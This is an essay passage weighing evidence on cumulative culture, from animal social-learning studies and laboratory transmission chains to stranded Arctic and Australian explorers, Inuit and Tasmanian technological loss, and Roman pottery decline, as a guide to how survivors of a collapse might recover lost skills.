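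The other study, *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024), gave a sort of vending machine to each of two groups of chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary, 66 animals in all. To get a few peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open while putting the ball in, and push the drawer back. None of the chimpanzees managed this in three months, although about 75 balls lay near the machine in each enclosure.

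The researchers then trained one female from each group over eight days and put the machine where her companions could watch. Within two months, 14 of the other 64 chimpanzees had learned to use it. Each of the 14 had seen at least nine successful attempts first, and animals that had seen more successes tended to learn faster. But a chimpanzee called Maggie saw the machine work 289 times and never learned to use it.

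### Could the animals have invented these skills?

Some researchers explain animal traditions by the "zone of latent solutions", the set of behaviours that each member of a species could invent for itself in suitable conditions. On this view, a young chimpanzee that sees others at a termite mound learns that there is food there and that sticks are involved, then works out the technique for itself. The whole group ends up fishing for termites in much the same way without copying the technique from one another. Captive apes have invented nut-cracking with no one to copy, which supports this account. If it is right, ape traditions can't build up beyond what a single ape could invent.

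Both 2024 studies tried to answer this objection by first showing that the animals did not invent the skill, but this doesn't prove that they couldn't. If we treat the 66 chimpanzees as independent trials, finding zero inventors is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with about 4% of chimpanzees being able to find the solution within three months. The machines then stayed in the enclosures for another eight months and caretakers found no balls inside them, which makes a figure that high less likely. Bridges and colleagues can't rule out that one bee in a million could open their box. Their control bees did have more time than most get in nature, since one study found that bumblebees forage for only about eight days on average.

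In the second phase of the chimpanzee study, the researchers added a trained female as a demonstrator, but they also moved the machine from the enclosure to the mesh beside the indoor area and had an experimenter supply the peanuts. They did not test a group with the new arrangement but without a trained female, so the move might account for some of the learning. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also say that further studies are needed to establish whether the chimpanzees copied the technique or only learned what to use and where.

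*The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (Whiten and Rutz, 2025) describes an older experiment with a better control. Researchers taught chimpanzees in two groups to get food out of an artificial fruit, using a different two-step method in each group. Each method spread through its own group and then to a second and third group. Two other groups had the fruit but no trained animal, and they never got any food out. This makes it harder to believe that every animal found the method unaided, though a critic could still argue that the demonstrations only directed the animals towards a method they could have worked out themselves.

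It seems fairly likely that chimpanzees can learn some things from each other that they would rarely or never invent. This falls well short of cumulative culture. In both 2024 studies, people designed the solution and trained the first animals, and nobody showed that the learners had improved on it.

### Accumulation that stops and accumulation that continues

Other animals sometimes improve a behaviour over generations. Japanese macaques began washing sweet potatoes in a stream in 1953. Within a decade they were also dipping them in seawater between bites, perhaps for the taste, and some later dug their own pools so others couldn't steal the food. This may count as cumulative culture if repeated improvement is enough, but probably not if the result must also be something no individual could invent alone, since one clever macaque could presumably have thought of digging a pool.

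Repeated improvement may not take much intelligence. Pairs of homing pigeons find more direct routes home if researchers repeatedly replace the more experienced bird with a novice. Dalmaijer (2024), in *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, reproduced this in a simulation. The simulated birds knew roughly where home was, stayed close to their partners, remembered landmarks and avoided sharp turns. A novice had no habitual route, so it tended to drift towards home and pull its partner slightly that way. It then memorised the improved route. With the best settings, route efficiency rose by about 0.09 per generation, on a scale from 0 to 1, but it hardly changed in pairs that stayed together. Routes can't improve further once the birds fly in a straight line.

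Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude from a wide range of animal examples that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans. Whiten and Rutz describe evidence consistent with this, including house finches that appear to have copied their songs with more than 99.9% accuracy over 44 years. Morgan and Feldman considered seven other explanations for the power of human culture and compared it with other ways that organisms pass on traits without changing their DNA. They settled on open-endedness, meaning that human culture can produce new kinds of variation without limit.

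In ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?*, Morgan suggests that other animals are limited by how they think. They may find it hard to imagine long sequences or subgoals, which are steps worth taking only because they make a later step possible. He gives the example of making breakfast for his sons, which involves getting out the pots, measuring, cooking and serving, each with its own smaller steps. The bees that refused to push an unrewarded tab fit this idea well, but the chimpanzees fit it less well, since they learned to fetch a ball that was useless until they had opened the drawer. Chimpanzees can evidently handle some subgoals, so the difference would have to be that people can handle more of them, nested more deeply.

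Open-endedness is hard to test, because nobody can tell from a few decades of observation whether a tradition has reached its limit or is just changing slowly. Early humans observed for that long might have looked limited too, because their artefacts were simple for most of prehistory.

If Morgan and Feldman are right, the accumulation claim still holds but needs more careful wording. The claim allows for some cumulative culture in other species, so a cumulative tradition among pigeons doesn't refute it. But humans may have been able to accumulate so much more than pigeons partly because of how individual human minds work. Accumulated technology would then explain most of the difference between people now and people 50,000 years ago, but less of the difference between people and chimpanzees.

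Survivors of a collapse would have lost much of their accumulated technology, but they could presumably still make long plans with many nested steps. Some psychologists think people learn even basic mental skills such as imitation from those around them, and people might learn nested planning the same way. If so, survivors would have to pass on this skill too, though any community that still talked to its children and gave them jobs to do would probably manage that without trying.

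## Laboratory experiments on passing skills along chains and groups

Generations of craftspeople take too long to observe, so psychologists imitate the passing of skills between them in short experiments. In a transmission chain, one person attempts a task, the next sees the result and tries the task, and so on. Participants leave after their turn, so an improvement lasts only if someone else picks it up. Each position stands for a generation, though it may last only a few minutes.

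Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen pioneered such experiments, as Whiten, Biro and colleagues (2022) recount in *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*. Groups of four built towers out of spaghetti and modelling clay as members left and new ones joined, and the towers grew taller over the generations. Other researchers keep the same group together for many rounds and let its members see each other's work. These experiments have no generations, but they show whether people do better with more colleagues to learn from.

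### Whether larger groups do better

In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew such tools on a computer in 15 rounds (Science News Explores, *Bigger groups make better tools*). A program scored each tool by how much food it would catch, and the students saw their teammates' scores. Most first attempts were worse than the tool in the video, much as Henrich's model assumes. In groups of 8 and 16, the final tools were as good as the video's or better, though the two sizes did about equally well. Andersson and Read reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014) and concluded that larger groups had done worse, so this experiment is weak evidence on its own.

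*Sociality influences cultural complexity* (Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, 2014) compared learners who had one model (a person to learn from) with learners who had five. In one experiment, beginners learned to use an image-editing tool. Over ten generations, those with five models got steadily better, while those with one did not improve. The other experiment began with people trained as experts in tying knots, so it is closer to what might happen after a collapse. Learners with one model lost the skill faster than learners with five. By the last generation of both experiments, everyone with five models was better than everyone with one.

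In Henrich's equation, going from one model to five adds as much skill per generation as going from 1,000 learners to 5,000. Experiments with only five models therefore test the mechanism he proposed for whole populations, though they can't show that it works the same way at both scales.

Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, got the opposite result with paper planes. Each student had five minutes to fold a sheet of A4 paper into a plane, then threw it three times from a chair, and only the longest flight counted. In the chains, students first spent a minute and a half studying each plane from the previous generation. Other students built eight planes in a row, working alone.

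| Condition | Students | Chains | Change in flight distance, first to eighth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 31 | 31 | +1.38 m |
| One model | 128 | 16 | +1.21 m |
| Two models | 128 | 8 | +0.22 m |
| Four models | 256 | 8 | −0.23 m |

Fay and colleagues think the results differ because learners could ignore the worse models more easily in some studies than in others. In all three studies, learners knew how well each model had done. But Derex's students could open only one teammate's design per round, from a list ranked by score, and most of Muthukrishna's knot-tyers chose to watch a single person. The plane builders had to look at everything. People can hold about four items in working memory, and a single plane, its flight distance and the way to fold it already take up three.

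To check this explanation, the researchers rated how closely each new plane resembled the older ones. As expected, students with more models copied less closely. But they favoured the better planes as much as students with one model did, so the extra planes seem to have made them copy less accurately without making them choose worse. The larger groups also folded more complicated planes, which may have been harder to copy anyway.

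The task probably matters too. Most students have folded a paper plane before, and those working alone improved as much as the chains with one model, so they may have had little to gain from other people. Those working alone also had more practice, though, because people in chains built only one plane each. Few people could work out an unfamiliar knot so easily. Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson (2017), in *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, found that an experienced partner helped people with the most complex knots, but that seeing the finished knot was enough for simpler ones.

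These experiments suggest that having more people to learn from helps when a skill is hard to work out alone and learners can concentrate on the best person. In Vaesen's simulations, too, population size hardly mattered unless learners preferred skilled teachers. A settlement with three good welders might therefore do better if each apprentice spent months with one of them than if everyone watched all three.

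### Groups that share less

People who always copy the best performer may all end up doing the same thing. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) used a game to test whether this holds groups back. Players tried to cure a virus by mixing three ingredients at a time. They started with six ingredients, which allowed 56 mixtures. Two of these mixtures each unlocked a new ingredient that began a separate path to better ones. After the third step on either path, players could go further only by combining the third ingredients from both paths.

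According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students played a game in groups of six. In half of the groups, each player saw everyone else's remedy after each of 72 trials. In the other groups, players worked in pairs, and individuals sometimes visited another pair during the second half of the game.

The fully connected groups did better at first. But players usually took up a new ingredient within two trials of its discovery, so the whole group soon followed one path. Switching to the other would have meant lower scores for a while. On average, these groups reached their best remedy after only 35 trials. None of the 12 found the third ingredient on both paths, whereas 7 of the 12 partly connected groups did, and all 7 then combined them. Such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few groups.

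The game favoured partial connection because players had to combine separate discoveries to make progress and couldn't forget anything they had learned. Derex and Boyd warn that small, isolated groups outside the laboratory would lose more know-how, and they expect an intermediate level of contact to work best. A later simulation, *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* (2021), supports both points. Fully connected networks took about 65% longer to combine discoveries than the least structured of the partly connected networks. But networks with more structure spread a new product more slowly and were more likely to lose it.

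Survivors would benefit most from trying a variety of methods where the old textbook method no longer works, for example because the right ore or fuel has run out. Ten towns might then each try a different kind of furnace and compare results. Survivors would gain little from exploring alternatives to a technique that still works as written.

### Recipes without the tools

*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) used a game that resembles, on a small scale, rebuilding technology after a collapse. Players combine basic resources to make simple tools, use these to make better tools such as axes, and eventually cut down trees and carve totem poles. Each new player inherits a record of the recipes for every tool found so far, but not the tools themselves, and has to make each one again before inventing anything new.

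The researchers tested 570 students. Scores rose along the chains of four people, and groups of four did better than groups of two, as in earlier studies. But students who played alone for four sessions on separate days, inheriting their own records, did best. After three sessions, they had more items to remake than people in the chains, yet they took only 3.2 minutes of a 25-minute session to remake them, compared with 8.7 minutes for people in the chains.

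Both had complete recipes, so the difference must come from things the recipes left out. Practice made the returning players faster, and they could remember which combinations had failed. Even in a game that required almost no physical skill, complete written instructions didn't pass on everything the previous player knew.

Catching up also took longer as the chains went on, rising from 20% of a session after one generation to 35% after three. Derex and colleagues point to models in which people eventually spend all their time learning what earlier generations knew, and progress stops. Real societies delay this by dividing the learning among specialists, but a small group of survivors would have fewer people to divide it among. The researchers expect that learners would catch up faster if they inherited tools as well as recipes. If so, a working lathe could help survivors more than additional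 manuals would.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In 2019, Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested the cultural niche view that people can improve a technology without understanding it. They used a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide to any of 12 positions. It rolls faster if the weights are near the hub, which makes it easier to spin, or if its centre of mass starts high and slightly to one side, which gives it a quicker start.

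Fourteen chains of five French students tried to make the wheel faster. Each student had five trials and could see the last two settings and speeds of the person before. On their last trial, the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres per hour and the fifth averaged 145.7. The maximum was about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap between the first students' average and the maximum. But when students were shown ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster, the first students scored 4.6 on average and the fifth scored 4.5, compared with 3.3 expected from guessing.

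In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a short written theory. This made no clear difference to speed. Only 6 of the 56 people who inherited a theory got one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better than people with no theory, but the other one worse, probably because they stopped trying wheels that would have taught them about it.

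In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the psychologist François Osiurak argues that the test was faulty. It offered three answers, "Wheel 1", "Wheel 2" and "No difference", and the last was always wrong. Students who assumed that all three would be right about equally often would have lost marks however well they understood the wheel. His team in Lyon built a copy of the wheel, wrote two tests of 24 questions without the "No difference" answer, and added a control group that never used the wheel. This time, understanding improved along with the wheel's speed.

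Osiurak and Reynaud (2020), in *The elephant in the room*, argue that research on cumulative culture has concentrated on social skills such as teaching and imitation and has neglected technical reasoning, the ability to think about how physical objects work and apply this to new problems. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others* (2025) adds some evidence from brain scans. The brain network associated with technical reasoning is active when people watch somebody make a tool or teach toolmaking, so copying may itself involve reasoning. But the scans can't show how much technical reasoning contributes to improvements in a technology.

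Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. Speed rose again. Scores on the multiple-choice test were unrelated to speed, but people with faster wheels wrote better theories. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test missed what participants had learned, because it asked them to compare wheels when they had practised building them. This criticism is fair, but people later in a chain inherited both faster wheels and better theories, so speed and theory quality would tend to rise together even if understanding did nothing to increase speed.

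Derex and his co-authors didn't deny that people reason, and noted that the students' choices were far from random. The weights could be set in 12⁴, or 20,736, ways, and a chain got most of the way to the best speed in 25 trials, which would be hard to do without some good intuitions. They claimed only that a technology can improve without its users understanding it better. The Lyon and Gothenburg results suggest that understanding often does improve, but neither shows that the wheels would have stopped getting faster without that improvement.

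### Copying a technique and restoring it

People who copy a technique without understanding it can manage well until they lose the example they are copying or have to use different materials. If a chain lost its best wheel setting, a new chain could probably find a good one again in 20 or 25 trials. Finding a good setting for a more complicated tool would be much harder. With ten adjustable features instead of four, there would be about 62 billion settings, and if the features affected one another, people couldn't adjust them one at a time. Each trial might also use a week's charcoal. Högberg and colleagues suggest that any group reinventing a technology would have to repeat much of the original trial and error.

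Correct explanations could shorten the search. *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy* (2026) compared people who inherited a finished solution with people who inherited only a rule of thumb. Their total scores were 18% and 16% higher, respectively, than those of people who started with nothing. People with a finished solution made more use of what they had and explored less, but their last attempts were not reliably better. A rule of thumb takes up less space than a collection of finished designs and may be easier to adapt. Survivors would also have textbooks, which are far more reliable than the theories students write after five trials with a wheel.

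Survivors without sound explanations might also keep practices that don't help. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (2026), 480 people in 40 chains chose nutrients for plants in a virtual field. After the first generation, participants saw advice and scores from three predecessors and picked one to learn from. Inefficient solutions that looked appealing still persisted and held back improvement. The scores were partly random, as real harvests are, so waste was hard to spot.

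Some know-how decays even when people try to copy it exactly. *The neural underpinnings of repeated skill transfer in human cultural evolution* (2025) followed five knots along chains of learners. Errors built up, and most knots ended up different from the originals, though some simplified versions still worked. The figure eight survived better than the sheet bend.

Real crafts differ from these tasks in ways that could make recovery either easier or harder than the experiments suggest. Sessions in Gothenburg lasted 20 to 35 minutes, and participants moved the weights by computer. Some didn't notice at first that there was a real wheel in front of them. The last people in each chain wrote worse theories, probably because they knew that nobody would read them. An apprentice potter has years to practise, handles the clay and needs the pots to hold water, so may learn things that a student wouldn't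 in five trials. But recovery could also be harder, because the experiments didn't include hunger, equipment wearing out, or teachers dying before the next learner arrived.

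## Stranded explorers and isolated populations

Real emergencies include hardships that laboratory experiments leave out. Supporters of the accumulation claim point to two kinds of natural experiment, or comparisons that arose by accident. In the first, capable outsiders are stranded where local people live well. In the second, a small group loses contact with its neighbours and then loses techniques that would still be useful.

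### What an Arctic winter demands

Boyd and colleagues ask readers to imagine being marooned in November on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where average temperatures in the winter months are between −25 and −35 °C. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, have lived there for almost a thousand years. They and their neighbours needed at least these things to get through the year:

- Clothing: The best came from caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. Women scraped, wetted and stretched the hides until they were soft, and cut them into a bell-shaped parka that held heat but let moisture out when the wearer pushed the hood back. They sewed with sinew, using needles so fine that the holes were narrower than the thread. Winter footwear had five layers.
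- A snow house: The entrance tunnel lay lower than the main room, which reduced heat loss. Skins hung inside the walls kept the snow close to freezing while the room warmed to between 10 and 20 °C.
- A lamp: There was no firewood, so people burned seal fat in a hollowed stone with a wick of moss. They also needed the lamp to melt ice for drinking water.
- A harpoon: Seals keep breathing holes open in the sea ice. A hunter sniffed a hole to check that a seal still used it, felt its shape with a curved piece of antler, laid a scrap of down over the opening and waited, sometimes for hours, for the down to move. The harpoon's head came off in the seal but stayed tied to a line.
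- A bow: Hunters had only driftwood, horn and antler, which are weak when stretched. They lashed a web of sinew along the side of the bow that stretches, probably because no glue would hold in the damp cold.

These skills would be hard to learn one at a time, because the lamp burns seal fat, seal hunters need warm clothes, and the clothes are made from caribou skin.

### Franklin, Ross and Amundsen

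Sir John Franklin left Britain in 1845 to look for the Northwest Passage, with two ships, nearly 130 men, a large library and food for three years. In September 1846, ice trapped the ships off the north-west coast of King William Island. Franklin died the next June. In April 1848 the 105 survivors abandoned the ships and headed south, dragging sledges, and all of them died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dogs, and then completed the first voyage through the passage. According to *The Changing Landscape of Arctic Traditional Food* (Lougheed, 2010), Amundsen credited his success at the South Pole in 1911 to what he had learned from Inuit.

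Boyd and colleagues argue that Franklin's men were as good at improvising as the Netsilik and had two years to do it, so intelligence can't have been enough to keep them alive. In a Maclean's interview, *Humans' capacity for culture is the key to our success*, Henrich goes further, saying the men died because Franklin thought the Inuit were ignorant and wouldn't consult them.

But Amundsen had only six companions. The expedition of John Ross and his nephew James may be a better comparison. *Why Ross Survived When Franklin Died* (Bayne, 2020), by a former British diplomat and distant relative of the Rosses, examines it. They took a party of 23 to a nearby peninsula in 1829, lost their ship to the ice and got home in 1833 after four winters, with three men dead. About a hundred Inuit settled next to them in the first winter, and James spoke their language fluently.

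The Rosses' men learned less from the Inuit than one might expect. They never mastered the snow house and refused to eat seal until they were close to starving. James once drove eight dogs so hard that six died. The men did learn to trap animals and use snow as insulation, but the Inuit also saved them partly through trade, by selling them skin clothing. The men also depended on fish (2,800 salmon in 1831 alone) and on stores left by a naval ship wrecked there years before.

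Franklin's 105 survivors were too numerous for that kind of help. Inuit groups in the region were small and lived near the margin of survival, and the hunting parties that met the sailors could not have fed so many extra people. The men had also chosen a bad route. Parts of King William Island are rich in game, and the Inuit name for its main harbour, where Amundsen wintered, means "lots of fat". But the west and south coasts, where Franklin's men walked, had hardly any people, and so few animals that even a hundred expert Netsilik hunters might have starved there.

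Illness is another possible explanation. The men had lived on naval rations for three winters, and 24 had died before the rest left the ships. *Cannibalism*, a medical review, lists lead poisoning from tinned food, botulism and scurvy among the proposed causes of the disaster. But scurvy could itself have resulted from a lack of know-how, because fresh meat prevents it. The Rosses' men had scurvy too, and recovered when they got fresh meat in spring.

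Henrich's explanation, that Franklin refused to ask, looks too simple. Franklin had used an Inuit interpreter on his expeditions in the 1820s, and he had been dead for ten months when the men set out. The Admiralty sent no interpreter because it assumed the crews would never need to go far from the ships. For most of the two years that Boyd and colleagues mention, the men had ship's food and little reason to practise hunting seals. By the time they needed to know how, they were weak and had perhaps a few months left. Their deaths are therefore poor evidence of what healthy people could work out if they started early, though they do suggest that a library and a large store of food can delay the need to learn until it is too late.

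### Burke and Wills

Henrich and McElreath, in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, give the example of Robert Burke, who set out in 1860 with William Wills, John King and Charles Gray from a camp at Cooper's Creek in the middle of Australia. They had camels, a horse and food for twelve weeks. They took eight weeks to reach the tidal swamps of the north coast, and Gray died on the way back. The other three returned to the camp in April 1861, a few hours after the party waiting for them had given up and left.

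The Yandruwandha, who lived along the creek, gave Burke, Wills and King fish and cakes of nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can be ground into flour. Burke drove some visitors off with gunfire. The three men then gathered and ground nardoo themselves, and ate a good deal of it, but kept getting weaker. Burke and Wills died around the end of June. King went to live with the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a search party found him in September.

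The handbook chapter *Cultural Evolution* (2015) says the men died because they didn't know the local methods for detoxifying plants. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and John Earl and Barry McCleary suggested in 1994 that the explorers had left out the steps that make the plant safe to eat. The men were already exhausted and underfed, so it is hard to say how much of the harm came from the enzyme.

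This case is a fairer test of improvisation than Franklin's expedition, because a small party, desperate to eat, had weeks to experiment in a place that supported other people. The men copied the grinding, which they could see, but the damage came on too slowly for them to tell that they had missed something. Manioc poisoned West Africans for the same reason. King survived because people fed him, without having worked out how to live there himself.

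Henrich told Maclean's that he has "a library" of such stories. We can't infer from a collection of disasters how often stranded people fail, because those who coped are less likely to become examples. This is one reason to share Vaesen and Houkes's doubts about how much these stories prove.

### The Polar Inuit

The Polar Inuit, or Inughuit, of north-west Greenland seem to have lost know-how their ancestors had. Explorers who wintered with them in the 1850s and 1860s reported that they had no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fish spears), and that their snow houses lacked long entrance tunnels. They couldn't hunt caribou, and they caught few of the fish that filled local streams. Boyd and colleagues blame an epidemic in the 1820s, which killed the older people who knew how to make these things. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions, so they had no examples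 left to copy.

The group must have lost its kayaks before the date given, because John Ross met them in August 1818 and recorded in *A Voyage of Discovery to the Arctic Regions* (1819) that they had "no knowledge of canoes". According to Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow (2018), in *Introducing the North Water*, the group had also lost its bows and leisters by then. An earlier epidemic could still be responsible. Ross's evidence is thin, since he met the group only a few times, never saw more than about 18 people, and had an interpreter who struggled with the dialect. But if he was right, the group may have forgotten that kayaks existed, whereas Boyd and colleagues think it remembered them but couldn't remake them.

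Ross instead blamed the lack of wood and the short time each year when the sea was open. Mathiassen, in *Ethnology of the Greenland Eskimos*, also blames lack of wood, and thinks the group had gone without kayaks and bows for several hundred years. A dog sled that Ross brought home shows how scarce wood was. Vitale and Grønnow (2024), in *Of Skin and Bones*, counted 89 pieces in it, nearly all whale bone, walrus bone, ivory or antler, with only three small bits of wood. The makers had reused parts of older sleds and lashed everything together with about 55 metres of sealskin thong. They could clearly still solve technical problems.

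A shortage of wood explains the loss of kayaks quite well, because they need a long, light frame. It explains the loss of bows less well, since other Inuit made them partly from antler and horn. It can't explain why the snow houses lacked a tunnel, which takes only snow to build. But Mathiassen says the Polar Inuit spent most of the winter in stone houses with sunken doorways and may not have needed better snow houses.

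The remains of one kayak also cast doubt on a gap of several centuries. Walls, Knudsen and Larsen (2015), in *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century*, dated pieces of antler from a kayak found in Washington Land, a nearby part of Greenland. They argue that people there hunted from kayaks until shortly before the colonial period. LeMoine and Darwent (2016), in *Development of Polar Inughuit Culture in the Smith Sound Region*, suggest that epidemics and the colder climate of the Little Ice Age both contributed to the loss. That seems the most likely explanation. If cold and isolation had already made boats rare, a few deaths might have been enough for the skill of building them to be lost.

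The techniques came back with a small party of migrants. Guy Mary-Rousselière tells their story in *Merqusâq (Ca. 1850-1916)*, a profile of one of them. More than forty Inuit from the Baffin Island region moved north in about 1851, led by a shaman called Qitlaq and another man. A British explorer told them that Inuit lived in Greenland, and Qitlaq became determined to find them. Most of the party lost faith and turned back, and many of those later starved. About sixteen people reached Greenland in the early 1860s. One of them told the Danish explorer Knud Rasmussen in 1903 that they had taught their hosts to build kayaks, shoot with bows, spear salmon and add tunnels to their snow houses. The newcomers adopted the local sledge, which they thought better than their own.

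This route is evidence about whether people could have reinvented the techniques. The Polar Inuit had at least 44 years to reinvent them, from 1818 to about 1862, and there is no sign that they did. They took up the tools as soon as somebody showed them how. Their kayaks around 1900 looked like the broad ones of Baffin Island, not the slim ones of West Greenland, which suggests that they copied the newcomers' boats instead of reviving a local design.

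However, the knowledge and the wood for kayaks reached the Polar Inuit at about the same time. Whalers had begun trading wood to them after Ross's visit, and by the 1860s it was an important material for sleds. Explorers' counts of the population fell from 140 in the 1850s to about 100 in the early 1860s, and numbers rose after the migrants came, but foreign diseases probably caused part of the fall.

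This recovery owed a lot to luck. It took a chance conversation, a very stubborn shaman and a neighbouring people who still had the skills. Survivors of a worldwide collapse might have no such neighbours.

### Tasmania

Rising seas separated Tasmania from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and its people probably had no further contact with outsiders until Europeans arrived. In the 1960s the archaeologist Rhys Jones excavated caves at Rocky Cape, on the north-west coast. Bone points were common in the older layers but became rarer and disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared around the same time. European visitors later described people who ate shellfish but refused fish, and who had only about two dozen kinds of tool, far fewer than people on the mainland had.

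Jones thought isolation had caused a general decline, which he called a "slow strangulation of the mind". Many archaeologists rejected the idea, and the phrase became notorious. Henrich's model, built for this case, keeps the link with isolation but doesn't require anyone to have become less able.

Other archaeologists, such as Sandra Bowdler and Harry Allen, replied that the changes could have been sensible. People may have stopped fishing because seals, shellfish and land animals gave them more food for the same effort. They may have used bone points to make fitted clothes, and needed fewer of them once the Ice Age ended. Henrich answers that the climate turned colder again around the time the last bone points vanished. Europeans found people facing cold, wet winters in loose skin capes and grease, though warmer clothes would surely have helped.

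It is also uncertain what the Tasmanians lost. The historian Rebe Taylor has questioned whether they ever stopped eating fish, and has argued that they probably could make fire, which some earlier writers had denied. The record of bone tools depends heavily on a few sites. Some mainland tools may have come into use only after the sea rose, in which case the Tasmanians never had them. A short list of tools can also understate a people's skill. Vaesen and Houkes give the example of the ancient wooden spears from Schöningen in Germany, which have only one part and are fairly easy to make but take great skill and knowledge of the prey to use.

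The disappearance of bone points is the best-supported loss, but it does not fit Henrich's model well. The model predicts that people lose their hardest skills first, and a sharpened bone is among the simpler things people make. The loss would fit better if the hard skill was tailoring and people stopped using the points when they stopped tailoring, but nobody has found any tailored clothes. Whatever the cause, Tasmanians lived for thousands of years with the smaller toolkit, so the losses did not threaten their survival as a people.

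### Counting tools and people

Researchers have also compared many societies instead of relying on single cases. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the types of tools that ten societies in Oceania used to get food from the sea. All ten lived on islands and shared much of their ancestry, which makes the comparison fairer.

| Society | Population | Contact with other groups | Kinds of tool |
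|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | Low | 13 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | Low | 22 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | Low | 24 |
| Yap | 4,800 | High | 43 |
| Lau Fiji | 7,400 | High | 33 |
| Trobriand | 8,000 | High | 19 |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | High | 40 |
| Manus | 13,000 | Low | 28 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | High | 55 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | Low | 71 |

On a line fitted to the logarithms of these figures, a society with ten times as many people has a little under twice as many kinds of tool. The correlation is 0.81, or 0.72 without Hawaii. Contact seems to matter too. Four of the five societies with more tools than their population predicts had a lot of contact with others, and four of the five with fewer had little. But ten societies is a small sample, and better tools may have led to larger populations instead, since better fishing gear can feed more people.

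In 2005 Mark Collard and colleagues compared the toolkits of 20 foraging groups and found that population size didn't predict how many tools a group had or how complicated they were. The best predictor was the environment, which they used as a proxy for the risk of running out of food. A specialised harpoon is worth making where missing a seal can mean starving. The Netsilik fit this pattern, since they lived in small groups and had some of the most elaborate equipment of any foragers. In a later study of small-scale farmers and herders, however, Collard and colleagues found that larger populations did have more kinds of tool.

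In 2016, Krist Vaesen, Collard and two co-authors argued that population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity. They said that the models rested on doubtful assumptions about how people learn, and that the evidence from foragers mostly contradicted the models. Henrich and eight co-authors, including Boyd, Derex and Kline, replied the same year that the theory is about how many people share ideas, whereas the studies of foragers had counted members of a named ethnic group, who may learn a great deal from their neighbours. They also argued that foragers learn first from their parents and later from more skilled people as well.

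The reply is partly right, because a forager may meet hundreds of people from other bands over a lifetime. The Netsilik belonged to a chain of Inuit groups that stretched across the Arctic, while the Polar Inuit had lost contact with it. But if researchers can enlarge the relevant population whenever a small group has complicated tools, no evidence can count against the theory. They need to measure contact separately from tools, as Kline and Boyd tried to do.

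Later work has focused on this problem. Kenichi Aoki argued in 2018 that much of the confusion came from a mismatch between what the models describe and what researchers can observe. In 2022 Dominik Deffner, Anne Kandler and Laurel Fogarty showed in simulations that a population can behave like a much smaller one when many people learn from the same few. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* still described the findings on population size and contact as "extremely contradictory" in 2023, and the 2026 study of ancient South America still assumed a threshold. The case that contact affects technology now looks stronger than the case that population size does.

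A skill may be lost if only a handful of people have it. The anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described Melanesian islands that lost their canoes when the few craftsmen who made them died, and everyone else did without canoes.

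## What the archaeological and historical record shows about collapse and recovery

The Melanesian islands that lost their canoes had small populations, but much larger societies have also lost techniques. Archaeologists can often estimate how much these societies lost and how long recovery took. The best-measured case is the western Roman Empire, which broke up during the fifth century AD.

### Pots, tiles and coins after Rome

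Pottery is a good guide to everyday Roman industry, because people break it often and the pieces don't rot. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins (2005) points out that Roman potters made excellent, fairly standardised wares in huge quantities. Traders carried some of them hundreds of miles, and both rich and poor people owned them. He thinks western Europe didn't match this again until perhaps the fourteenth century, some 800 years later.

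The decline varied by region. The table draws on another extract from Ward-Perkins's book *The Fall of Rome*.

| Region | Pottery after the end of Roman rule |
|---|---|
| Britain | Only hand-shaped pots, most of them crumbly and impractical |
| Parts of coastal Spain | Only hand-shaped pots |
| Northern Italy | Some solid wheel-made pots, but by the seventh century mostly one shape of cooking pot |
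| Southern Italy and the Rhineland | Practical wheel-made pots, which still travelled quite widely in the seventh century |
| North Africa | Fine tableware for export until the late seventh century, in shrinking quantities |

Tiled roofs and coins also became scarce in the late fifth century, according to *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilisation 3* (2006), a blog post about the same book. In Roman times even modest farm sheds had tiled roofs, and it took several centuries for tiles to become that common again. The shortage of coins made it harder to trade with strangers, and so harder to make a living from a single craft.

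But people can stop using something without forgetting how to make it. Tiles are heavy, and a farmer who can no longer get them cheaply may manage quite well with thatch. There is better evidence from Britain that people lost techniques as well as the money to pay for them.

### Britain after 410

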